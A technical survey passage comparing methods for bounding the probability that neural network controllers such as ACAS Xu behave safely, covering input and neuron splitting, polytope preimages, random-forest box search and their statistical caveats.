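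Within a minute, ProbabilityBounds reached a tighter upper bound than ε-ProVe on 16 of the 36 networks, and on 13 of them it did so before ε-ProVe had finished. ε-ProVe had the tighter bound on the other 20.

ε-ProVe does best where violations are rare or absent. On networks 3_2, 3_3, 4_2 and 5_3, it took one second to report an unsafe fraction of 0%. After a minute, ProbabilityBounds could prove only that the fraction was below 0.54% to 1.37%. A single round of safe samples settles the whole region for ε-ProVe, whereas a proof has to cut the region until the bounds are tight enough.

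However, ε-ProVe's upper bounds don't include the purity allowance, which is up to half a percentage point if the runs used R = 99.5%. When the allowance is added, ProbabilityBounds has the tighter upper bound on 27 of the 36 networks after a minute, and its bound needs no confidence level.

Plain sampling is faster for an estimate, but ProbabilityBounds is the better choice when the result has to be certain and a gap of half a point is acceptable. It could also supply boxes for a shield, because every settled box comes with a proof. However, the implementation needs to store only the running totals, and the published results don't include the number of boxes.

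### Robustness around single inputs

The same method can measure how stable an aircraft advisory is when the sensor readings are slightly off. Converse and colleagues had already done this for ACAS Xu network 1_1 with their tool, SpaceScanner. It uses concolic execution to divide the input space into polytopes instead of boxes. Concolic execution runs the network on actual inputs and records the conditions that determine each path through it.

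Boetius and colleagues repeated the study with 25 reference inputs, five for each advisory. They let the distance and the angle to the intruder vary by up to 5% of their full ranges and kept the other three inputs fixed. For each reference input, they bounded the probability of each of the five advisories, which makes 125 problems. They stopped when the gap between the bounds was at most 0.1 points.

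ProbabilityBounds took 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. Converse and colleagues reported a mean of 33 minutes, about 94 times as long, for SpaceScanner on a more powerful computer. The problems weren't identical, because the original training data isn't public and Boetius and colleagues had to draw their own reference inputs at random. Still, the different inputs are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

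These problems are also much easier than φ2 because only two inputs vary, so halving the gap just doubles the number of boxes. This is probably why the gap fell to 0.1 points in seconds here, while for φ2 it was still 0.6 points on two networks after an hour.

Around each of the 25 reference inputs, at least 62% of the perturbed inputs led to "clear of conflict", even when the reference input itself called for a turn. Converse and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion about the network, but 25 points are too few to show which conclusion is right.

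### Learning which cut to make

BaBSB follows a fixed formula, but a program could learn from earlier runs which cuts work well. Swisa and Katz did this for Marabou, a verifier that splits on whether a ReLU is active or inactive instead of on an input. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, first on the choices of existing rules and then on its own choices. The penalty for a choice grows with the number of further splits it leads to.

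The agent trained for about two hours on roughly 5% of the problems. On the remaining 170 ACAS Xu safety problems, with a limit of one hour each, the results were:

| Rule | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 147 | 693 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s |

The learned rule solved only two more problems than the best fixed rule, and its average time was 10% below Polarity's. It saved about 3.7 hours in total compared with Polarity, slightly more than the time spent on training. On 2,970 robustness problems around single inputs, the learned rule solved 2,848, compared with 2,826 for Polarity, and took 6% less time on average.

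All of these are yes-or-no problems, so a learned rule for ProbabilityBounds would need a different goal, such as reducing the unresolved probability as quickly as possible. Boetius and colleagues suggest learning as future work but haven't tested it.

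## Cuts that follow the network's neurons

ProVe, ε-ProVe and ProbabilityBounds all cut boxes into smaller boxes, so a slanted border always leaves some boxes unresolved. Neuron splitting instead cuts a region along the surface where a hidden node of a ReLU network switches between "on" and "off". A node is on if its weighted sum z is positive and off if ReLU replaces z with zero, so the surface consists of the inputs at which z = 0. For a node in the first hidden layer, z = w·x + b, so the surface is flat and its angle depends on the weights w. In deeper layers, the surface usually has bends.

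A network with two hidden nodes can compute the running example:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x1 − x2),

because any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Both nodes switch on the line x1 + x2 = 0.5. Above the line only the first node is on, and y is positive. Below it only the second is on, and y is negative. A single cut along the line therefore settles the whole square and gives an unsafe fraction of exactly 12.5%. ε-ProVe and ProbabilityBounds still hadn't finished after 1,535 boxes.

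The border between safe and unsafe inputs usually doesn't coincide with a node's surface. In the toy network y = 3 ReLU(3x2 − x1) − ReLU(5x1 − x2), the nodes switch at x2 = x1/3 and x2 = 5x1, but the border is x2 = 0.8x1. Two neuron cuts are still enough to calculate the unsafe fraction exactly. Above x2 = 5x1, the second node is off and the output is safe. Below x2 = x1/3, the first node is off and the output is unsafe. In between, both nodes are on and y = 10x2 − 8x1, so the border is a straight line and the unsafe fraction is exactly 40%.

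Larger networks have too many nodes to fix every one as on or off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden nodes, which allows up to 2^300 combinations. A practical method has to stop early and use bounds for the nodes it hasn't fixed.

### Polytopes from linear bounds

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a target region, such as the safe inputs, with polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides at any angle. It starts from linear bounds like those CROWN computes. ProbabilityBounds uses only the highest and lowest values of these bounds on a box, whereas PREMAP keeps the linear expressions. If a·x + b ≤ g(x) throughout a region, every input there with a·x + b ≥ 0 is safe, and these inputs form an inner polytope. The upper bound similarly gives an outer polytope that contains every safe input in the region. If the property requires several inequalities to hold together, each one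 adds a flat side.

In the two-node version of the running example, let z1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5 and z2 = −z1. Over the whole square, ReLU(z1) ≥ z1 and ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.25z2 + 0.375, so

y ≥ 1.25z1 − 0.375.

The right-hand side is at least zero when x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8. The inner polytope covers 68% of the square, which proves, before any cut, that the unsafe fraction is at most 32%. In this example, the first box in ProbabilityBounds does not tighten its bounds on the unsafe fraction.

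PREMAP also tunes the bounds. When z can have either sign, αz is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z) for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN would set α = 0 for the second node, which gives y ≤ 0.75z1 + 0.375 and doesn't prove that any of the square is unsafe. With α = 1, the bound becomes y ≤ 1.75z1 + 0.375. Its right side is negative when x1 + x2 is below 0.286, so at least 4.1% of the square is unsafe. PREMAP searches for the values of α that make the inner polytope as large as possible, or the outer one as small as possible.

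That search needs the polytope's volume, which takes a lot of computation to find exactly. PREMAP estimates it by drawing random points in the region and counting how many fall inside the polytope. The count changes in jumps, so PREMAP replaces it with a smooth score for how far each point lies inside or outside the polytope, and then follows the gradient.

After a neuron cut, PREMAP can tune a second set of numbers, called Lagrange multipliers, that use the neuron's known sign. Zhang and colleagues tested them on an image of a handwritten digit with noise added to every pixel. At a noise level of 0.07, the multipliers reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40 and the time from 131 to 29 seconds. At 0.09, they raised coverage from 16.5% to 75.1%.

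### Which region to cut, and where

PREMAP next cuts the region with the largest estimated gap between the target and the inner polytope:

gap = volume of the region × (samples in the target − samples in the polytope) ÷ number of samples.

Unlike in ProbabilityBounds, a large region can wait if its polytope already covers nearly all of the target there.

The user decides before the run whether PREMAP cuts inputs or neurons. Input cuts go through the midpoint. To choose which input to cut, PREMAP computes polytopes for the two halves that each cut would produce and picks the input with the best total score. To choose a neuron, it picks the one that divides the region's samples most evenly, which requires only one run of the network on the samples and no new bounds.

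The surface where a deeper node switches between on and off can be bent, but a polytope's sides must be flat, so PREMAP replaces the surface with a hyperplane taken from the linear bounds on z. One option is to keep only inputs for which these bounds prove whether the node is on or off, but this leaves an uncovered strip between the two polytopes. Zhang and colleagues also allow any hyperplane between the two bounds, which closes the strip. However, this may put some inputs from the strip in the wrong polytope, whose output bounds don't necessarily hold for them. Only the first option clearly keeps every inner polytope inside the target.

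### Input cuts against neuron cuts

An earlier version of PREMAP scored each input by estimated volume alone. In the first rounds, the inner polytope is often empty whichever input the tool cuts, so every input scores zero. The smooth score still shows which cut brings the polytope closer to the region. On three control tasks, using the smooth score reduced the number of inner polytopes by 43.6% and the time by 51.0% on average. The largest reductions, about 81% in both number and time, were on Lunarlander. For outer polytopes, the number fell by 50.8% and the time by 49.6% on average.

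Zhang and colleagues then compared input and neuron cuts on one narrow region per task, with a coverage target of 75%:

| Task | Inputs | Input cuts | Neuron cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 3 polytopes; 4.2 s | 106 polytopes; 12.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 36 polytopes; 35.1 s | 134 polytopes; 14.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 2 polytopes; 3.6 s | 226 polytopes; 34.9 s |

Input cuts needed far fewer polytopes than neuron cuts. Halving an input's range can fix many nodes as on or off at once, whereas PREMAP's neuron cuts fix one node at a time. Input cuts were still slower on Lunarlander, because the tool computes new bounds for every input it considers. A 784-pixel image would require bounds for 784 pairs of polytopes per cut, which can exceed a graphics processor's memory.

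### A better choice of neuron

PREMAP's neuron rule ignores how much a cut would improve the bounds. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, tested ten scores for choosing a node, including PREMAP's. One of the new ones is the distance between ReLU and its upper line at z = 0. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, this distance is

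−l × u ÷ (u − l).

It is 0.375 for both nodes in the running example, and this constant kept the bounds above from being exact. Three other scores also account for how strongly the node affects the output.

Björklund and colleagues tried random mixtures of the ten scores and measured how much coverage improved per second. Coverage tended to improve faster with mixtures that included the three output-weighted scores and more slowly with those that included PREMAP's even-division score. Their tool, PREMAP2, uses a mixture of the distance score and the three output-weighted ones.

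PREMAP had a reason to prefer even cuts. As Björklund and colleagues describe it, PREMAP draws one large set of samples and divides it at every cut. Ten even cuts leave each region with about a thousandth of the samples, and uneven cuts leave some regions with fewer. PREMAP2 draws new samples when a region has too few. It also looks for nodes that have the same state on all of a region's samples and fixes them together, before the slow computation of bounds. In the running example, this would fix the second node right after a cut on the first. In tests on image networks, the new scores helped most, followed by such shortcuts.

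Björklund and colleagues compared the two tools using neuron cuts and a ten-minute limit. The input regions are the same as in an earlier test of PREMAP with input cuts, which provides a third set of results. Each cell gives coverage, number of regions and time.

| Task | PREMAP, input cuts | PREMAP, neuron cuts | PREMAP2, neuron cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 75.5%; 66; 31 s | 26.6%; 4,662; 600 s | 77.6%; 16; 21 s |
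| Lunarlander | 75.1%; 67; 48 s | 48.8%; 4,930; 600 s | 75.0%; 172; 30 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 75.1%; 211; 183 s | 0%; 3,725; 600 s | 46.5%; 1,421; 596 s |

With neuron cuts, PREMAP2 is at least 20 times as fast as PREMAP on the first two tasks. It is less than twice as fast as PREMAP with input cuts, and those times come from separate experiments. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP with input cuts reached the target in about three minutes, but PREMAP2 didn't reach it in ten. So input cuts are still worth trying for tasks with four to eight inputs.

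The results for images are much clearer. Björklund and colleagues let every pixel in a small patch of a traffic sign take any color, and asked for inner polytopes covering 90% of the patches that leave the label unchanged. Among the cases where at least one tool needed a cut, PREMAP reached that target for 32% with a fully connected network and 30% with a convolutional one. PREMAP2 reached it for 79% and 68%. ProbSpec, a tool by Boetius and colleagues that cuts inputs, reached it for 4% and 5%.

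### Where sampling affects the result

If the bounds are sound, every input in an inner polytope belongs to the target, regardless of which samples the tool drew. The tool uses samples to choose which region and node to cut and how to tune the bounds, so an unlucky draw can only slow the search.

The reported coverage is less certain because it is the polytopes' volume divided by the target's volume, which PREMAP estimates by sampling. On one digit image with a noise level of 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN returned no answer after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage in 3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that the 100% figure is subject to sampling error, so it doesn't prove that the label never changes.

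The same issue affects proven bounds on the safe rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that PREMAP can soundly confirm that "at least 90% of inputs are safe", but their proof uses the exact volume of the polytopes, while their pseudocode estimates it. For Cartpole and Lunarlander they report 90.0% against a threshold of 90%, which leaves almost no room for estimation error. A box has an advantage here because its exact volume is the product of its side lengths.

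A fairness test by Björklund and colleagues shows how large the sampling error can be. They estimated how often a small network predicts a high income for women and for men. The network has two hidden nodes, and PREMAP2 fixed both, so its polytopes were exact and sampling was the only source of error. The estimates averaged 58.4% for women and 69.5% for men. Both averages are above ProbSpec's bounds for the same network, which are 56.4% to 57.4% for women and 67.8% to 68.8% for men. The inputs were not uniformly distributed, and weighting the samples to match their distribution reduced the effective sample size for men to about 7% of the samples drawn.

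PREMAP2 can estimate this uncertainty by redrawing its samples with replacement many times, recalculating the volumes each time and using the spread of the results as a confidence interval. With 2,000 samples per region, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most image tasks.

### Bounding the probability of each branch

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, use neuron cuts to check whether a network meets a condition with at least a given probability, such as 95%. A branch in their method is a set of nodes with a fixed state, on or off. The method repeats four steps:

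1. Compute linear bounds on the output and on the sum z of every fixed node in the branch.
2. For the lower bound on the branch's probability, count only inputs for which the linear bounds prove that the output condition and all the node states hold. For the upper bound, count every input for which they might hold.
3. Add up the bounds over all branches. Stop if the total lower bound reaches 95% or the total upper bound falls below it.
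4. Otherwise, take the branch with the widest gap and fix one more node, which produces two new branches.

Once every node is fixed, the two bounds coincide, so the method always finishes in theory.

Wang and Tsiotras choose which node to cut on using its uncertainty level, the probability that the linear bounds do not determine the sign of z for a randomly drawn input. After a cut on that node, such inputs could belong to either branch, so a high uncertainty level leads to wide gaps. Their first rule works through the layers in order and fixes a node only when all earlier layers are settled, because the bounds on z are then exact and the uncertainty level is zero. The second rule ranks nodes by how much a cut would improve the output's lower bound, using an estimate from Bunel and colleagues. It then picks the highest-ranked node whose uncertainty level is at most 1%.

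The table shows the share of problems each method solved within two minutes on six public benchmarks. PROVEN is an older method that uses linear bounds without cuts, and PV is Boetius and colleagues' tool, which cuts the input space.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN, no cuts | PV, input cuts | Neuron cuts, layer order | Neuron cuts, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
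| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 81.7% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (MNIST) | 784 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

With up to five inputs, neither kind of cut is always better, though input cuts solve nearly twice as many ACAS Xu problems. With 30 or more inputs, neuron cuts do better on every benchmark. On cifar100, most of the success comes from the linear bounds, since PROVEN solves 49% of the problems without any cuts.

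Which neuron rule works better depends on the type of network. On a fully connected digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 1,024 nodes, layer order solved 56.7% of problems and the ranked rule solved 20%. On a convolutional one with 32 channels, layer order solved 53.3% and the ranked rule solved 83.3%. Convolutional networks can have tens of thousands of nodes, so many of the cuts made in layer order are probably on nodes that barely affect the output.

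The bounds hold with certainty only if the branch probabilities are exact. Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 samples and report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems. The true confidence is probably somewhat lower, because the method checks its stopping condition after every round, while the confidence formula accounts for only one check.

Sampling also removes much of the reason for making the cuts. One could answer most of these questions with similar confidence, and without computing any bounds, by running the network on 100,000 random inputs. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to get the reference answers for their smallest networks. Exact probabilities would make the method more useful, but they note that these can take a long time to compute when there are many inputs.

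### Choosing between an input and a neuron

PREMAP uses one type of cut for the whole run, while *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) compares inputs and neurons at every cut. Its networks use smooth Bernstein polynomials in place of ReLU. These neurons have no on and off states, so a neuron cut divides the range of z.

The comparison rests on an exact formula for the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds on the output. The gap is a sum with one term per node:

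θ = size of the node's effect on the output × distance between the node's upper and lower lines.

Halving the range of z reduces the distance to about a quarter, so it removes about ¾ of that node's θ. Halving an input's range narrows the range of z a little at every node. If a share S of a node's range comes from that input, the cut removes about

θ × (1 − (1 − S/2)²)

from that node's term. BernBRS adds this up over all nodes and makes whichever cut removes more.

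This helps explain why neuron cuts do better when there are many inputs. Suppose d inputs contribute equally, so S = 1/d. With five inputs, one input cut removes 19% of the gap, and a neuron cut is better only if a single node accounts for more than a quarter of the gap. With 784 inputs, an input cut removes only 0.13%, so a node needs to account for just 0.17%.

BernBRS can also cut on several nodes at once. It confines each node to the central range where nearly all sampled values of z lie, and puts the rare values on either side into separate regions. With p nodes this gives at most 2p + 1 regions, compared with 3^p if it combined every range of every node.

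Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on image classifiers against a method that cuts only inputs, giving both about the same time. The input-cutting method failed in all 108 runs to prove that any part of the image region belonged to the target, despite making a median of 4,095 cuts. With about 400 cuts, BernBRS covered between 2% and 85% of the target on average, depending on the network. Coverage fell as networks grew wider, in one case from 25% with 100 nodes per layer to 2% with 500. BernBRS also shrinks each region by working backwards from the output condition, so the choice of cut may account for only part of its advantage.

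## Many random trees instead of one

On Dubinsrejoin, ε-ProVe returned 4,929 boxes before it ran into memory problems, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to its single tree of splits. Their alternative, RF-ProVe (Random Forest Property Verifier), grows many small trees and pools the best boxes from each.

A single tree can return so many boxes because its boxes never overlap. Suppose a robot has six sensor readings between 0 and 1, arranged in three pairs, and an input is safe if both readings in at least one pair exceed 0.5. Three overlapping boxes, one for each pair, describe the safe region exactly. A tree that splits on the pairs in turn returns one box for the first pair. The remaining inputs then lie in two separate boxes, so the tree returns two boxes for the second pair and, by the same process, four for the third. The total is seven boxes instead of three, and with ten pairs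 it would be 1,023 instead of ten. A separate tree that starts with the second pair can return that pair's region as a single box.

### How RF-ProVe works

RF-ProVe looks for the region where the network's output meets a condition, for example the safe region:

1. Draw 20,000 inputs uniformly from the whole input region and label each one by running the network.
2. Grow a set of decision trees. Train each on a bootstrap sample, which consists of random draws with replacement from the labelled inputs, and allow at most five successive cuts.
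3. Take one tree and collect the final boxes, called leaves, that contain only safe samples.
4. Draw fresh samples from each of these boxes and discard the box if any of them is unsafe.
5. Add the surviving boxes to the list, and remove any box that lies wholly inside another.
6. Estimate the coverage with 10,000 test inputs. If it is below the target, return to step 3 with the next tree.

The trees differ because each is built from a different bootstrap sample, which repeats some inputs and leaves out about 37% of them. Random forests normally also restrict each cut to a random subset of the input dimensions.

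A tree with five levels of cuts has at most 32 leaves. At most 16 of them can be wholly safe, since there is no reason to cut a box whose two halves are both safe. The leaves tend to be large: with eight inputs, each leaf spans the full range of at least three of them. Marzari and colleagues prefer many shallow trees to a few deep ones because deep trees tend to fit chance patterns in the sample.

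### Choosing a cut with the Gini index

The Gini index measures how mixed a set of samples is. If a share p of them is unsafe, the index is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

The Gini index is the probability that two samples picked at random (with replacement) have different labels. It is 0 for a pure set and peaks at 0.5 for an even mixture. A cut's score is the average index of its two parts, weighted by their numbers of samples. The tree uses the cut with the lowest score.

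In the running example, 12.5% of the square is unsafe, so G starts at 2 × 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.219. Two possible cuts of x1 compare as follows:

| Cut | Unsafe share, left | Unsafe share, right | Weighted average of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.188 |
| x1 = 0.32 | 34% | 2.4% | 0.32 × 0.449 + 0.68 × 0.047 = 0.175 |

The tree therefore cuts at about 0.32, although a cut at 0.5 would immediately make half of the square pure. If the next cut can be on either input, the tree cuts x2 at about 0.36 on the left and 0.12 on the right, and all four parts are still mixed. Cuts close to the border score better on the Gini index, so pure leaves appear only further down the tree.

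### Why the boxes need fresh samples

A leaf may contain only safe samples by luck, because we used the same samples to choose the tree's cuts. Suppose 10% of a box is unsafe, in tiny spots scattered evenly throughout it, and the box contains 100 samples, about ten of them unsafe. If we sort the samples along one input, the longest run of safe samples between two unsafe ones typically contains about 25 samples. Two cuts can isolate that run in a leaf that looks entirely safe, even though about 10% of it is unsafe.

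For a leaf chosen before sampling, the probability of 25 safe samples in a row would have been only 0.9^25, or about 7%. But a tree that searches for such runs finds one almost every time. Drawing 25 new samples from the leaf would expose the mistake 93% of the time. ε-ProVe avoids the problem by drawing new samples in every box after cutting it.

Drawing fresh samples from a box takes little computation, since each uniform point needs just one random number per input. Regions with slanted sides are harder to sample. When few random points land in such a region, PREMAP2, the tool by Björklund and colleagues, starts from a point inside it, picks a random direction and moves to a random point along it. It repeats this several times before recording a sample, because successive points are correlated.

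Marzari and colleagues ran RF-ProVe with and without the check. Each cell lists the number of boxes, the coverage, the error (the share of the boxes' volume outside the target region), and the time.

| Task | Without fresh samples | With fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 19; 75.48%; 0.39%; 2.6 s | 22; 76.8%; 0.3%; 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | 190; 76.33%; 3.54%; 20 s | 42; 75.63%; 0.3%; 59 s |
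| Dubinsrejoin | 308; 90.26%; 3.43%; 39 s | 136; 90.08%; 0.3%; 66 s |

Without the check, the error on Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin is about seven times the permitted 0.5%. The check reduces the error more than tenfold on both tasks but makes little difference on Cartpole. It also removes more than half of the boxes on the two harder tasks, probably because many rejected leaves are small and near the border. RF-ProVe then needs more trees to reach the same coverage, which would explain part of the extra time.

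### Two gaps in the purity check

RF-ProVe skips the fresh samples when a leaf already contains enough training samples. For a purity of 99.5% at 99.9% confidence, Wilks's bound requires 1,379 samples, so any pure leaf with at least 6.9% of the training samples passes automatically. The bound doesn't apply to these leaves, because the same samples determined their edges. These leaves are probably common on easy tasks, where a few boxes cover most of the target.

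The skipped check may help explain the measured errors. A box with an error of 0.3% would pass a check on 1,379 fresh samples only 1.6% of the time, so an average error of 0.3% on three different tasks is surprisingly high. Checking every leaf would be an easy fix, because 1,379 runs of the network take less than a millisecond at the speed of plain sampling on ACAS Xu.

The number of samples per box is also too low for a guarantee that covers all the boxes together. According to the paper's text, the sampling budget depends on the largest possible number of boxes, but the pseudocode uses the formula for a single box. The published budget of under 1.5 million fresh samples for 1,024 boxes fits the single-box formula, which gives 1,379 samples per box, or 1.41 million in total. Marzari and colleagues consider forests with up to 32,000 candidate boxes. RF-ProVe would need about 3,450 samples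 per box for a guarantee that covers all of those together at 99.9% confidence.

### Results on four tasks

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and PREMAP, which computes proven polytopes from linear bounds. The coverage target was 90% for VCAS and Dubinsrejoin and 75% for the other two. The cells have the same format as before. The RF-ProVe results are averages over three random initializations.

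| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15; 90.8%; 0%; 12.8 s | 122; 90.48%; 0.02%; 0.65 s | 15; 90.5%; 0.06%; 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | 66; 75.5%; 0%; 32.4 s | 72; 76.47%; 0.27%; 2 s | 22; 76.8%; 0.3%; 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | 97; 75.1%; 0%; 85.4 s | 440; 76.51%; 0.5%; 12.2 s | 42; 75.63%; 0.3%; 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002; 78.7%; 0%; 656 s | 4,929; 85.02%; 0.3%; 260 s | 136; 90.08%; 0.3%; 66 s |

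RF-ProVe returned 3 to 36 times fewer boxes than ε-ProVe, and it was the only method to reach the target on Dubinsrejoin. But ε-ProVe took less than half as long on Cartpole and about a fifth as long on Lunarlander, even though Marzari and colleagues write that RF-ProVe needs less time across all tasks. A developer who doesn't mind a longer list of boxes would do better with ε-ProVe on those two tasks.

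PREMAP probably failed on Dubinsrejoin because it ran out of rounds. Zhang and colleagues allowed 1,000 rounds in their own tests, and each round adds about one polytope, so a total of 1,002 polytopes suggests that PREMAP stopped at that limit. In their earlier test on the same region, PREMAP needed 677 polytopes and 590 seconds to cover 75%. The next 325 polytopes apparently added only 3.7 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 90% would take about another thousand polytopes, and more if progress kept slowing.

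The comparison of box counts with PREMAP is only approximate. Marzari and colleagues write that all the methods return boxes, but PREMAP's polytopes can have slanted sides, so each can fit the border more closely than a box can. The comparison also leaves out PREMAP2, which passed 75% coverage on Cartpole with fewer regions than RF-ProVe, and with proofs. On Dubinsrejoin, however, PREMAP2 covered less than half of the target, even on a narrower input region.

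The experiments don't show how much of the improvement over ε-ProVe comes from using many trees. RF-ProVe also limits tree depth to five, chooses cuts by the Gini index and bases all its cuts on one set of samples drawn at the start. On VCAS, its 15 boxes would fit in a single tree. Running ε-ProVe with a lower split limit, or RF-ProVe with one tree, would help separate these effects.

### More inputs

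Marzari and colleagues also tested RF-ProVe on synthetic data with 2 to 30 inputs, again using 20,000 training samples but allowing an error of 5%. Coverage stayed above 75% and the error below 5%. The numbers of trees and boxes both grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

These results are encouraging, but they probably depend on the rule that generated the data. Five cuts can restrict at most five inputs, so with 30 inputs every leaf spans the full range of at least 25. Such a leaf can be pure only if a few inputs determine the label. If the border depended equally on all 30 inputs and ran through the middle of the region, almost every leaf would be mixed, and more trees of the same depth would not help.

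### The price of overlapping boxes

ε-ProVe's boxes are disjoint, so adding their volumes gives the total volume they cover. RF-ProVe's boxes come from different trees and may overlap. In the example with three pairs of sensors, each pair's box covers a quarter of the input region, and the three volumes add up to 75%. But the share of inputs in at least one box is 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8%. Anyone who added the volumes would put the unsafe fraction at 25% instead of 42.2%.

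The seven disjoint boxes from the single tree do add up to 57.8%. We could cut RF-ProVe's boxes into disjoint pieces in the same way, but this would bring back the long list the method is meant to avoid.

RF-ProVe estimates coverage as the share of test inputs in the target region that fall inside at least one box. If half of the 10,000 test inputs are in the target region, the 95% margin of error at 90% coverage is about 0.8 percentage points. The estimate of 90.08% on Dubinsrejoin is therefore too close to 90% to show that the true coverage is above it. RF-ProVe also repeats the estimate after each tree and stops the first time it reaches the required coverage, so the final estimate tends to be slightly too high.

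Overlap also weakens the error bound. Marzari and colleagues state that if every box is at least 99.5% pure, at most 0.5% of the combined volume is wrong. Their proof treats the sum of the boxes' volumes as the volume of their union, which is correct only if the boxes don't overlap. Suppose ten boxes share a core of volume 95, and each extends it in a different direction by a further 5. If each extension contains an unsafe volume of 0.5, every box is 99.5% pure. The union has volume 95 + 10 × 5 = 145 and contains 10 × 0.5 = 5 of unsafe volume, so 3.4% of it is wrong. The unsafe volume is still at most 0.5% of the sum of the boxes' volumes, which gives a correct bound that is easy to compute.

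The trees aren't needed to find the unsafe fraction alone, because the 20,000 uniform samples from step 1 already estimate it with a 95% margin of error of at most 0.7 percentage points. The public code, *ProbVerNet*, returns the boxes, their number, the estimated coverage and the error, but not the unsafe fraction.

### What the coverage theorem assumes

RF-ProVe has a coverage guarantee with the same factor as ε-ProVe's, ((k − 2)/k)^d, where k again compares the sides of the safe boxes with those of a grid cell. To show that every safe grid cell ends up inside a returned box, the proof makes four further assumptions that don't match the method as tested:

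- Every cut must lie on a grid line. A cut chosen by the Gini index can pass through a grid cell and divide its samples between two leaves.
- Every leaf must be pure. A tree that stops after five levels usually leaves some leaves mixed.
- The trees' training sets must be independent. All the trees draw from the same 20,000 inputs, so if these include too few points in some cell, adding trees doesn't fix it.
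- Each grid cell must contain at least n training samples, where n is 1,379.

The last assumption requires a very large training set. If the grid cells have sides of length ξ, each cell has volume ξ^d, so the number of training samples m must exceed n/ξ^d. Marzari and colleagues set ξ = 2^(−5), or 1/32, because their trees have five levels. With two inputs (d = 2) and n = 1,379, m would have to exceed 1,379 × 32², or 1.4 million, which is 70 times as many samples as they used.

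A coarser grid needs fewer samples but gives a weaker guarantee. As with ε-ProVe, the cell's side can be at most 1/k, so m must exceed n × k^d. For a guaranteed coverage of 75%, this gives:

| Inputs | Smallest k | Training samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 310,000 |
| 4 (Cartpole) | 29 | 975 million |
| 8 (Lunarlander, Dubinsrejoin) | 57 | 1.5 × 10^17 |

With 20,000 samples and two inputs, the largest possible k is 3, and the guaranteed coverage is 11%. With three or more inputs, even k = 3 requires more than 37,000 samples, so the theorem gives no guarantee at 20,000. The main evidence for RF-ProVe's coverage is the estimate from the test inputs, which doesn't depend on the theorem's assumptions. Drawing new test inputs after the method has stopped would give that estimate a valid confidence interval.

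### Trees whose leaves come with a proof

Li and colleagues also use trees to choose boxes, but they keep the boxes disjoint and prove their labels. They grow one tree inside each unresolved box, starting with the most probable box, and test every leaf with CROWN's linear bounds. Leaves whose labels can't be proved this way become new unresolved boxes. As in ProbabilityBounds, the boxes with proved labels give bounds on the safe probability that hold with certainty.

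Li and colleagues train their trees on the network's outputs instead of on safe and unsafe labels. If a box contains both safe and unsafe samples, they discard most samples whose outputs are far from the safety threshold and draw replacements. This concentrates the samples near the border between safe and unsafe inputs, so the tree makes most of its cuts there.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, their tool left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability unresolved and took 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a tool that tracks sets of inputs through the network's linear pieces, left 4.6% to 12.0% unresolved and took longer on every network, though it ran without a graphics card. A basic search that always cuts the longest side timed out after two hours on all nine.

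RF-ProVe would probably be faster on the same networks, but its labels would be only statistical.

### Using the boxes to find training examples

Errors and overlaps matter less when the boxes only guide the search. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a similar set of random trees to train a safety certificate, a second network that marks the states from which a given controller should always stay safe. A violation is a marked state that breaks a safety rule or from which the next step leaves the marked region.

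The trees find boxes that contain many violations. Clement and colleagues draw states from these boxes, check each one directly and retrain the certificate on the real violations. Once the search finds no more violations, a complete verifier tries to prove the certificate correct. An impure box therefore wastes a few samples but can't lead to a false proof.

On a robot arm with six state variables, the trees produced certificates that covered 69.9% of the truly safe states on average, compared with 49.0% for a search that follows the network's gradient to individual violations. The trees took 1,732 seconds on average, and the gradient search took 7,955. The trees were also faster on the other four tasks, one of which the gradient search failed to finish in 150 minutes.

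In a further test, replacing the trees with uniform sampling raised the number of training rounds from 1,563 to 1,934 on a pendulum with two state variables. On the robot arm, uniform sampling didn't produce a verified certificate within 5,000 rounds, while the trees needed 2,129. Boxes probably help most when violations take up little volume, because uniform samples then rarely hit them.

On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the certificates from the tree-guided search covered 45.0%, slightly less than the 45.9% from the gradient search. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the boxes, which fit the task's curved borders poorly and so include many states that aren't violations. They suggest using rotated boxes or polytopes instead. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence for their explanation.
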